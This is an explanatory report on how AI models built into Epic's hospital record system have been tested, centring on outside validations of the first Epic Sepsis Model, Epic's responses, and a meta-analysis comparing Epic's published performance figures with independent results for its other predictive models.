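# Independent evaluation of AI built into dominant software platforms: the case of hospital record systems

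## What is platform-embedded AI, and what makes an evaluation independent?

Platform-embedded AI is artificial intelligence that the owner of a software platform builds into the platform and supplies to customers who already depend on it. In a hospital, the platform is the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which staff keep patient records, place orders and read alerts. The largest EHR vendor in the United States is Epic Systems, a privately held company. Along with its EHR, Epic now supplies risk scores, note-writing tools and many other AI features.

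Epic gives its customers figures on how well its models perform. Outside researchers have tested some of these models on patients at their own hospitals. Some matched Epic's figures, but several did worse, most clearly the first Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. The weight a figure deserves depends on what it measures, which patients it comes from and who ran the test.

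### Why a hospital keeps its record system

Almost everything that happens to a hospital patient passes through the EHR. Doctors use it to order blood tests, laboratories send back the results, nurses enter pulse and temperature, and the billing office works from these entries. In *A problem of Epic proportion*, Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026) call the EHR the "operational spine" of modern healthcare.

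Replacing a hospital record system is slow and expensive. The projects in Becker's Hospital Review's *10 most expensive EHR projects of ’25* were all Epic installations, costing from $51 million at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to $1.2 billion at Northwell Health in New York. These figures are for moving to Epic, but a hospital leaving Epic would also have to buy new licences, convert its data, redesign routines and retrain staff. Union Health, a small system with two hospitals in Indiana, has assigned more than two-thirds of its 66-person IT team to a changeover lasting about 17 months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Union Health’s Epic switch*.

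Hospitals therefore seldom change record systems. Record-system decisions in 2025 covered just 164 American hospitals, according to *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* by KLAS Research, a firm that tracks health-software buying. Some customers stay without wanting to. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* reports that 35% of the customers KLAS sampled from Oracle Health, Epic's largest rival, said either that they might leave or that they "want to leave but can't".

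Abulibdeh and colleagues want governments to regulate dominant record systems much like public utilities, but they also present the case for Epic. Hospitals choose it after long comparisons, customers rate it highly, and any complex business system is costly to leave. Sharing a vendor also helps clinically, since hospitals on the same system are more than five times as likely to exchange patient data. Which side is right hardly matters for testing AI, because either way a hospital that dislikes an AI feature can turn it off but cannot credibly threaten to abandon the platform over it.

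Epic's exact share depends on what one counts. Based on signed contracts, KLAS put it at 43.7% of acute care hospitals and 56.9% of hospital beds at the end of 2025. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that in June 2025, 2,784 (42.4%) of the 6,561 hospitals enrolled in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, used Epic. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, give 41.3% of the inpatient market for 2025.

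Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report the outlier, 53%, in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They used a 2025 survey of nonfederal acute care hospitals with a 55% response rate. They weighted the responses for size, ownership, region and several other traits, but not for record vendor, so the figure is too high if Epic's customers were more likely to respond. The safer estimate is a little over two-fifths of hospitals and more than half of beds.

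### How AI gets into the record

An outside company that wants to sell a hospital a risk score has to solve two problems that the platform's owner doesn't have: getting data out of the record and getting a result back in.

Epic trains its predictive models on data from a small number of hospitals, as Patel and colleagues describe, and then offers the finished models to its customers. A hospital can use a model unchanged or after localization, which means retraining or adjusting it on the hospital's own past data. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits to localize the second version of its sepsis model. Once in use, a model computes a score from what staff have already entered in the chart. The score appears on a screen the clinician already has open or triggers an alert.

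Generative tools, which write text, reach hospitals in the same way. In February 2026 Epic released AI Charting, which listens during a visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders, according to Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026). Hospitals can also choose outside applications from Epic's marketplace, where Yang and Graetz counted 12 listening-and-drafting tools in June 2025. Those tools may run inside Epic's screens, but they are not platform-embedded AI, because other companies build them and are responsible for them.

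Hospitals still strongly prefer the vendor's own product. Wachter writes in *Damn it, they're good* that the most common answer hospitals give about where they get their AI is that they are "Epic-first". Wachter chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and advises three companies that may compete with Epic. One hospital administrator told Wachter that a B-grade Epic tool would still be chosen over an A-minus tool from elsewhere. Hospitals have sensible reasons for this preference, though none is evidence that the tool works: it switches on inside software that staff already use, Epic will surely exist in five years, and the IT department doesn't have to sit through dozens of sales pitches.

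### What the measures mean

A risk score gives each patient a number. The usual first measure of its performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though a patient correctly given a 40% risk would now be given 20%. Measuring calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs, would reveal that error. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's models but could not compare calibration because most of the studies did not report it.

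A nurse on the ward never meets an AUROC. What arrives is an alert, and for that someone has to fix an alert threshold, the score at or above which the system warns a clinician. Once the threshold is in place, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and costs specificity. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to develop, the condition. It is the figure closest to what staff experience, and it depends on how common the condition is (its prevalence):

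PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients. In one hospital 7% of patients have the condition, and in the other 2% do.

| | 7% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 70 | 20 |
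| Correctly flagged | 42 | 12 |
| Missed | 28 | 8 |
| False alarms | 93 | 98 |
| PPV | 42 of 135, about 31% | 12 of 110, about 11% |

The model is the same in both columns, and most of its alarms are false in both, though it is not weak by the usual standard. Its sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86 if the scores of patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width. Patel and colleagues had enough studies to pool results for five Epic models, and the best of these reached 0.79.

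A model with a good AUROC can still produce all these false alarms because AUROC always compares one patient who has the condition with one who does not. At a prevalence of 2%, there are 49 patients without the condition for every patient with it. A 10% error rate among those 49 produces about five false alarms, compared with an average of 0.6 true alarms.

Real results can look worse. In 2024, Edelson and colleagues tested Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. Patel and colleagues tabulate the results, which include an AUROC of 0.80. At a threshold of 41, sensitivity was 50%, specificity was 91%, and only 6% of flags were correct. These figures imply that deterioration followed in roughly 1% of the cases counted. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the share of correct flags to 14% but reduced sensitivity to 24%.

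A model with a low PPV can still be useful. In the 2% hospital, a flagged patient is more than five times as likely as the average patient to have the condition. That is worth knowing if the response is a second look from a nurse, but much less so if the response is a course of antibiotics or a bed in intensive care. With eight false alarms for every true one, staff may also stop paying attention to the alerts.

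### Whose patients the test used

Since these figures describe a model and a group of patients together, a test on one group may say little about another.

Vendors start with internal validation, in which they test the model on records held back from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A good result shows that the model has learned general patterns rather than merely memorising its examples, but it cannot show how well the model will perform with different patients or in hospitals where staff keep charts differently.

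External validation tests the finished model on patients from places that did not supply its development data. This can reveal that a model works only where it was developed. Even so, good external results do not reliably predict how a model will perform at the next hospital. In the Edelson study of seven hospitals, which Patel and colleagues list under Yale New Haven, the Deterioration Index's AUROC ranged from 0.72 at one hospital to 0.85 at another.

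This is the argument for local validation, which tests a model on the patients of the hospital that will use it. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) treat accuracy checks, bias checks, and monitoring after the model goes live as separate parts of local evaluation. Patel and colleagues recommend that, before the model goes live, hospitals at least run it on live data with its output hidden from clinicians, which others call a silent trial. Hiding the output matters because if a visible alert prompts a doctor to treat early and the patient never deteriorates, a true alarm is recorded as a false one.

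Local validation results become outdated as patients and clinical practice change. Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely. If a tool flags 12 of 20 patients with the condition, its sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%.

Researchers need a trial of patient outcomes to show that a model helps patients, because accuracy tests don't measure whether patients fare better. They compare patients whose clinicians see the model's output with similar patients whose clinicians do not, ideally assigning them at random, and count deaths, transfers to intensive care or days in hospital. An accurate alert can fail to improve these outcomes because the doctor already knew about the problem, was too busy to act, or had no useful treatment to give. AI advice can also do harm. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a review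 by a Stanford–Harvard research network that describes clinicians following wrong AI recommendations and making worse decisions than they would have made without AI.

Outcome trials have a drawback too, because they test the model, the threshold and the staff's response together. A trial that finds no benefit may not show which part failed. Much of the research on medical AI stops far short of outcome trials. Handler cites a count of more than 500 studies, only 5% of which used real patient data.

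### Who ran the test

An evaluation is independent only if the vendor neither pays nor directs the people who run it, those people choose the data and the outcome to measure, and they are free to publish whatever they find. An external test may not meet these conditions, even if it covers many sites. Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model, an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, come from studies at three sites, and a vendor could add many more and still control the result.

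The condition about money and direction exists because a sponsor can pick friendly researchers or decline to fund the next project. Researchers who meet it can still have other interests. Wachter advises possible competitors of Epic, and the review by Patel and colleagues came largely out of Northwell Health, which is spending $1.2 billion on an Epic system. Readers should know both facts, though neither discredits the work.

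Control over a test's data and outcome can matter as much as funding. A sepsis model will look better if the test leaves out the patients who are hardest to assess, or if it credits the model with alerts that came after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Researchers who make these choices themselves can test a model where it might perform poorly. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, tested Epic's End of Life Care Index on people with metastatic cancer and found that it performed much worse than the vendor had stated.

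Freedom to publish is the easiest condition to overlook. Epic keeps its model briefs, the documents that describe each model and its performance, behind a customer login. A hospital may pay for a careful silent trial and choose the outcome itself, but if it doesn't publish the result, the next hospital can't learn from it. Wachter reports that people in the industry often insist on anonymity before criticizing Epic, though this is the impression of one physician with ties to Epic's rivals. Patel and colleagues warn that their pooled figures may make the models look better than they are, because researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results.

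## What happened when outsiders tested the first Epic Sepsis Model?

Epic's model was built to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and each hour of delay in treating it is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It is hard to spot early because a fever or a fast pulse can have many causes. Software that checks the chart every few minutes and flags possible sepsis before staff recognize it would be very valuable. Epic offered version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model to its customers as such a tool.

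Hospitals were running the Epic Sepsis Model by 2018. In 2021, Epic said 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### How the model scored a patient

Version 1 was a penalized logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. It multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

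risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are facts from the chart, such as age, existing illnesses, pulse, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The b's are weights learned from past patients. "Penalized" means that training discourages large weights, which keeps the model from relying on coincidences in its training data. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic used 405,000 patient encounters. According to Healthcare Innovation, they came from three health systems and the years 2013 to 2015.

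The score ran from 0 to 100 and gave the percentage chance that the patient would develop sepsis in the next six hours, as one of the model's later testers explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8. Few patients develop sepsis in any given six hours, so even a true 6% risk would deserve attention.

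### The Michigan test

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model. The university's hospitals had a licence for the model, and Singh chaired the committee that oversaw the hospitals' use of machine learning.

The team reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored these patients every 15 minutes. The researchers excluded stays in which its alerts could have reached staff, so the alerts could not have changed the patients' care.

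No single test can diagnose sepsis, so the researchers counted a hospital stay as sepsis if it met either of two standards. One was the surveillance rule of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which requires treatment for a serious infection together with failing organs. The other required a diagnosis code for sepsis, plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, 2,552 stays, just under 7%, involved sepsis.

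They then judged the model once per hospital stay, by its highest score. For patients with sepsis, they excluded scores from after onset, because a warning that comes when the patient already meets the definition of sepsis is not a prediction.

The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documents. An AUROC of 0.63 means that in more than a third of pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient without sepsis higher. The model was also poorly calibrated.

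Michigan used an alert threshold of 6. The published totals give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. Of the flagged stays, 12% involved sepsis, nearly twice the average patient's risk. Even if clinicians responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, Singh said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to assess 109, Healthcare Innovation reports.

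The researchers also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. They called antibiotics timely if the patient received them before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were not timely. It failed to flag 1,709 others, of whom 60% still received timely antibiotics and roughly 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the patients whose treatment came late, which is a weak result for a tool meant to find the cases that doctors overlook. Fierce Healthcare quotes the researchers as writing that it caught only 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but this is too harsh, because 183 is 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis.

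### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings, saying that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It said that a threshold of 6 was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while a higher threshold would give doctors and ward nurses many fewer false alarms.

The point about false alarms is fair. A higher threshold would have cut the 6,128 false alarms, but it could only have reduced the 843 true alerts too, and the AUROC would have stayed the same. Tuning can mean more than moving a threshold, but version 1 had fixed weights, so a hospital could change who received an alert and when, but not how the model ranked its patients. The study used a threshold of 6, which Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen for actual use from within the range Epic recommended.

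Epic also used one of the study's numbers to defend the model. It told Jercich that in live use the model would probably have identified "183 patients who otherwise might have been missed". These are the 183 patients who received antibiotics late, which doesn't prove that nobody had recognised their sepsis. They amount to one for every 38 stays the model flagged.

The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. The researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic answered that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and that accuracy figures were on its customer website. Both descriptions are accurate, because only customers could inspect the model.

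Singh said in the University of Michigan account that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but "we differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis". Epic had counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh considered that definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. On Twitter, Singh asked people to stop "dunking" on Epic, but argued that a company that runs the app store and builds its own models should face more scrutiny.

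In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published alongside the study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) recommended that hospitals employ data scientists to validate models locally, much as they already support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. Version 1 was a simple regression, but they cautioned that local teams might be unable to validate more complex models. In that case, they wrote, developers would have to publish how a model performed and where, or provide code and data on request.

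### How much depended on the hospital

Michigan is a large academic centre with very sick patients, so its result might not have applied elsewhere. Lyons and colleagues, with Singh again among the authors, tested the model in 2023 at nine hospitals belonging to one network. They used more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from them:

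| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

Six of the nine hospitals did better than Michigan, some of them by a good margin. None reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range.

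The model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. They thought such models might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. With only nine hospitals, the pattern is no more than plausible, and hospital H doesn't fit it well.

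Most of the network's sepsis cases were at Hospitals A and B, where the model ranked patients little better than chance. These two hospitals supplied about 41% of the encounters but, going by the rates in the table, nearly 60% of the sepsis cases.

The number of alerts could also change, even where the ranking held steady. Michigan Medicine reported that alerts from the model jumped across 24 American hospitals at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, although cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients.

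### Did the warning come in time?

The 2021 team had discarded scores from after the onset of sepsis. But doctors often order blood tests and antibiotics for a patient who looks unwell before the patient formally meets the definition of sepsis. A score that rises after those orders may count as an early prediction in a study while giving the doctor no new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. As the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, they used the earliest order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before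 the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then tested the model three times at a threshold of 6, changing only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

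The result in the first row is better than any Epic had published, while the result in the last row is no better than guessing. Before the first relevant order, the model flagged roughly 750 of the 3,766 cases and missed about 3,000. Its PPV of 5% was about the same as the share of all patients in the study who developed sepsis, so staff learned almost nothing from an alert at that stage.

This also explains some of the disagreement among studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs from outside tests of version 1 range from 0.47 to 0.83, and at Michigan the choice of scores alone produced a wider range.

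The last row is a harsh test, though, because in nearly half of the sepsis cases the first sign of suspicion was a lactate test, which a doctor may order as a precaution. An alert that came after the lactate test but before the antibiotics could still have been useful. When Kamran and colleagues ignored diagnostic tests and counted scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, slightly better but still poor.

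A second difficulty is that the model had less data early on. The typical chart held 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate this effect from any reliance on doctors' decisions, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On that comparison, more than half of the drop in Epic's AUROC might have happened to any model that had to predict so early. The rest fits the researchers' suspicion that Epic's model relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, since antibiotics were among its inputs.

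The three sets of results so far are not fully independent. Singh was an author of all of them, and Kamran's data cover the whole period of the 2021 study at the same hospital, so the 0.62 hardly counts as independent confirmation of the 0.63. Patel and colleagues pooled only these three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model.

Other teams also found that the warnings came late. One compared version 1 with older, simpler bedside scores at five hospitals, using 60,507 admissions from 2019 and 2020. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Epic's model was more accurate at its highest thresholds, but missed a larger share of cases and was slower than two of those scores. The researchers concluded that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis".

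Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the model on all 145,885 adult emergency visits in 2023 at two county hospitals in Houston, where most of the emergency patients were Hispanic or Black (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). They used the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which required a rise of two points on a standard organ failure score in a patient for whom staff had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. The threshold was again 6.

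The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them. For that window, the paper gives a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 7.6%. The sensitivity is somewhat inflated because it leaves out 1,703 visits in which the patient had both sepsis and an alert, but the sepsis did not follow the alert within six hours. When those visits are included, the model gave a timely warning in about 10% of the 5,433 visits with sepsis. With no time limit, so that even alerts after the onset of sepsis counted, sensitivity was 41.5% and PPV was 31.4%.

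The median warning time was zero minutes, so half of the alerts in patients with sepsis came after it had begun. The paper's timing figures are slightly inconsistent, since one passage gives the number of patients who received an alert in the six hours before sepsis as 1,126 rather than 550. Even the higher number would mean timely warnings in only about a fifth of the cases.

The Houston alerts were live, which makes the result harder to interpret. An alert may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that then helped a patient meet the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Alerts may also have lowered the model's measured performance by prompting early treatment, a problem that a silent trial avoids. The warning appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so the way the hospitals displayed it may have caused some of the delay.

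### Did patients get better care?

Epic responded mainly that these studies measured the wrong thing. In 2021 a spokesperson said the system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives", and pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. After Kamran's paper came out in 2024, the company told Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had studied the same model in clinical settings, with different routines, and had published findings of positive effects on patients.

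Some of that evidence compares a hospital before and after it switched the model on. In one such study, the death rate among patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. But hospitals change in many other ways from one year to the next, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the model's. The researchers called their result "hypothesis generating" and asked for a more rigorous design.

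MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, had already run a study with a more rigorous design. Tarabichi and colleagues published the quality-improvement study in 2022. MetroHealth randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care with or without an alert based on the model's score. When a patient in the alert group had a high score, a flag appeared in the record and the emergency department's pharmacist received a message. Among the 598 patients analyzed, those in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over the following 28 days, they also spent more time alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. Overall use of antibiotics and fluids did not rise.

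This study is the best evidence in the model's favour. Random assignment rules out the explanation that care was improving anyway, and the study measured what happened to patients.

Like other outcome trials, however, this one tested a package: the score, the flag and a pharmacist who could speed up delivery of the drugs. It can't show whether a cheaper trigger, such as a simple bedside checklist, would have done as well. It covered a few months in a single emergency department, so it provides little evidence about the inpatients whom the Michigan researchers studied. It also does not establish how many patients with sepsis the model failed to flag.

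The trial and the accuracy studies can both be right. A doctor may suspect sepsis and still take an hour to order antibiotics, and an alert to a pharmacist can shorten that delay even if it adds no new information. The benefit would then depend heavily on how a hospital responded to the alert. Mixed results elsewhere fit this explanation. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation by Burgin and colleagues, in which patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the model.

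### The replacement

Epic released a second version in November 2022, about 17 months after the Michigan study. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the changes. Version 2 replaces a regression with fixed weights with many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals train it on their own patients, using the Sepsis-3 definition. Its inputs still include medications that staff have given.

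Two of these changes closely match the criticism. Singh had objected to using billing codes to define sepsis, and the 2021 editorial had warned about moving a model from one place to another. Given the timing and the match, the outside tests probably influenced Epic, though it may also have had its own reasons to update a model trained on records from 2013 to 2015. Version 2 has since done better in outside testing, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, although it still produced many false alarms.

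Harris Health, which runs the two Houston hospitals, turned on version 1 across its whole system on December 4, 2022. By then, version 2 had been out for several weeks, and the Michigan results had been public for almost a year and a half.

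## Do Epic's other models, and its revised sepsis model, match the company's figures?

Besides the sepsis model, Epic trained other predictive models and supplied them to its customers. These estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate on the ward, die within a year, return to hospital soon after discharge or miss an appointment. In outside tests, some of these models match Epic's figures and others fall well short. The revised sepsis model ranks patients about as well as Epic says, at least in hospitals that first retrained it on their own patients.

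### How the review worked

Patel and colleagues published the first systematic comparison in March 2026. They registered their plan in advance and searched three medical databases for papers from January 2018 to August 2025 that tested an Epic model outside the places where Epic developed it. Of 2,348 records, 22 studies qualified. The reviewers accepted only peer-reviewed papers that reported an AUROC and excluded studies of what happened to patients once a hospital acted on a model's output, so the comparison does not include the MetroHealth trial, in which sepsis alerts led to faster antibiotics.

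The review counts over 2.3 million patients, but many of these are hospital stays, and one person can have several. It also counts some Michigan stays twice because two of the sepsis studies overlap.

For the five models with more than one study, the reviewers averaged the AUROCs using a random-effects model. This method assumes that a model's true AUROC differs from place to place, and it estimates the average of those true values. It gives each result this weight:

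weight = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

Here v is the uncertainty from the study's limited number of patients, and τ² is the variation between places. If places differ a lot, τ² is much larger than v, and every result gets nearly the same weight. A study of 871 patients can then count almost as much as a study of 215,731, which matters for the end-of-life model.

The reviewers assessed bias with PROBAST, a standard checklist covering a study's patients, the model's inputs, the outcome and the analysis. They had serious concerns about three of the five readmission studies and advised caution about two tests of the Deterioration Index that included only Covid-19 patients, but they kept all of these studies in the averages. They found no significant risk of bias in the three sepsis studies, but reviewers apply PROBAST to one study at a time, so it would not reveal the overlap between the two from Michigan.

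### Where the figures agree and where they don't

The Epic figures below come from the company's model briefs. For the deterioration, end-of-life and ICU mortality models, Epic listed figures for each test site separately, and the reviewers averaged them.

| Model | Outside studies | Outside AUROC (95% interval) | Epic's AUROC (95% interval) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.79 (0.77–0.80) | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.01 |
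| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.03 |
| End of life | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.13 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| ICU mortality | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 1 | 0.84 | None listed | – |

Patel and colleagues name three models that underperformed Epic's ranges: sepsis, readmission and end of life. They chose these because the intervals from outside evaluations do not overlap with Epic's. That rule leaves out the missed-appointments model, which has one of the largest shortfalls, because Epic gave no interval for it. It includes the readmission model, even though the shortfall is small and the two intervals meet at 0.73 once rounded. The three models with large shortfalls are sepsis, end of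 life and missed appointments.

Further details weaken the case against the readmission model. Epic's figure of 0.73 comes from a single Epic site. *External validation of EPIC’s Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index* (Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues, 2021) gives Epic's own results as a range from 0.69 to 0.74, which includes the outside average of 0.70. The outside average includes a result of 0.51 from 467 Duke University patients receiving antibiotics by drip or injection outside hospital, a narrow group for whom Epic did not design the model. The four results for general inpatients at American hospitals are 0.71, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76, and their simple average is 0.73, the same as Epic's figure.

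Even so, a model can match its vendor's figure and add little to existing tools. Hwang and colleagues tested Epic's readmission model at the cantonal hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, which was about to use it routinely. They compared it with two existing tools on 23,116 patients discharged in 2018, 5.1% of whom had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Epic's model, with 27 inputs, had an AUROC of 0.692. LACE+, a Canadian score with 11 inputs, one of which the researchers had to drop, reached 0.703, and a Swiss tool called SQLape reached 0.705. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the more complex model didn't rank patients better.

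The Swiss study tested Epic's model under difficult conditions. The hospital had not yet installed Epic's software in 2018, so the researchers rebuilt the score from its formula and translated American diagnosis codes and drug classes into local ones. The readmission rate in Epic's development data was 16.9%, more than three times Lucerne's. All three tools also failed a statistical test of calibration, although with so many patients, even small errors would cause a tool to fail.

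The end-of-life model's performance differed greatly between groups of patients, which the average doesn't show. The largest study covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older in the southeastern United States and found an AUROC of 0.82. The other two found 0.73 among 1,283 Stanford patients with metastatic cancer and 0.71 among 871 cancer inpatients at Northwestern University. The average is only 0.76 because it weights the three studies almost equally, even though the largest supplied 99% of the patients.

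Ranking is harder when almost everyone in the group is seriously ill. In the general group, 2.7% of people died within the study's time limit, compared with 23% of the Stanford patients. If Epic tested the model on a broad mix of patients, 0.82 is the fairer figure to compare with its 0.89. That cuts the shortfall from 0.13 to 0.07, which is still far too large for chance to explain in a study of that size. The lower figures matter too, because a doctor deciding whether to discuss end-of-life care is more likely to be treating someone with advanced cancer than a healthy 70-year-old.

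The choice of patients also affects how accurate the alerts are. At a threshold of 45, the model flagged 63% of the Stanford patients who died, and 38% of its flags were correct. In the general group, it flagged 23% of those who died at the same threshold, and 22% of its flags were correct.

Epic's model for predicting missed appointments scored higher in a special group of patients than in general primary care. A study of 92,457 primary-care patients at JPS Health Network in Texas found an AUROC of 0.58, barely better than guessing, while a study of 1,406 people with HIV in Chicago found 0.65. The pooled figure, which appears in the paper as 0.62 in one place and 0.61 in another, is about halfway between the two. The Texas result is probably the better guide for an ordinary clinic, and it is 0.19 below Epic's figure.

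Epic's figure for the Deterioration Index is the best supported. The seven studies produced 15 results, of which 11 lie within Epic's interval of 0.75 to 0.84, one is higher and three are lower. The lowest, 0.63, came from 500 Covid-19 patients, but two other Covid-19 groups gave 0.79 and 0.80, so the disease alone does not explain the low result. At least four of the 15 results come from the University of Michigan, which makes the agreement somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the index's alerts can still be false, as the Edelson study showed.

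The evidence on the last two models is thin. The Mayo Clinic tested the ICU mortality model on 63,775 patients and got a result within 0.01 of Epic's figure. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston tested the model that predicts whether an emergency patient will need an inpatient bed. The model did well, with an AUROC of 0.84 over 329,194 visits, but the review lists no Epic figure to compare it with.

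### What an average means for one hospital

All five averages come with a warning about heterogeneity, the extent to which results differ from study to study. The usual measure is I²:

I² = (Q − df) ÷ Q

Q adds up how far the results lie from their average, giving precise studies more weight. df is the number of results minus one, which is about what Q would be if the results differed only by chance. An I² of 93%, the lowest among the five models, means that chance accounts for about 7% of the scatter. The rest reflects real differences in the patients, the hospitals or the way researchers ran the tests.

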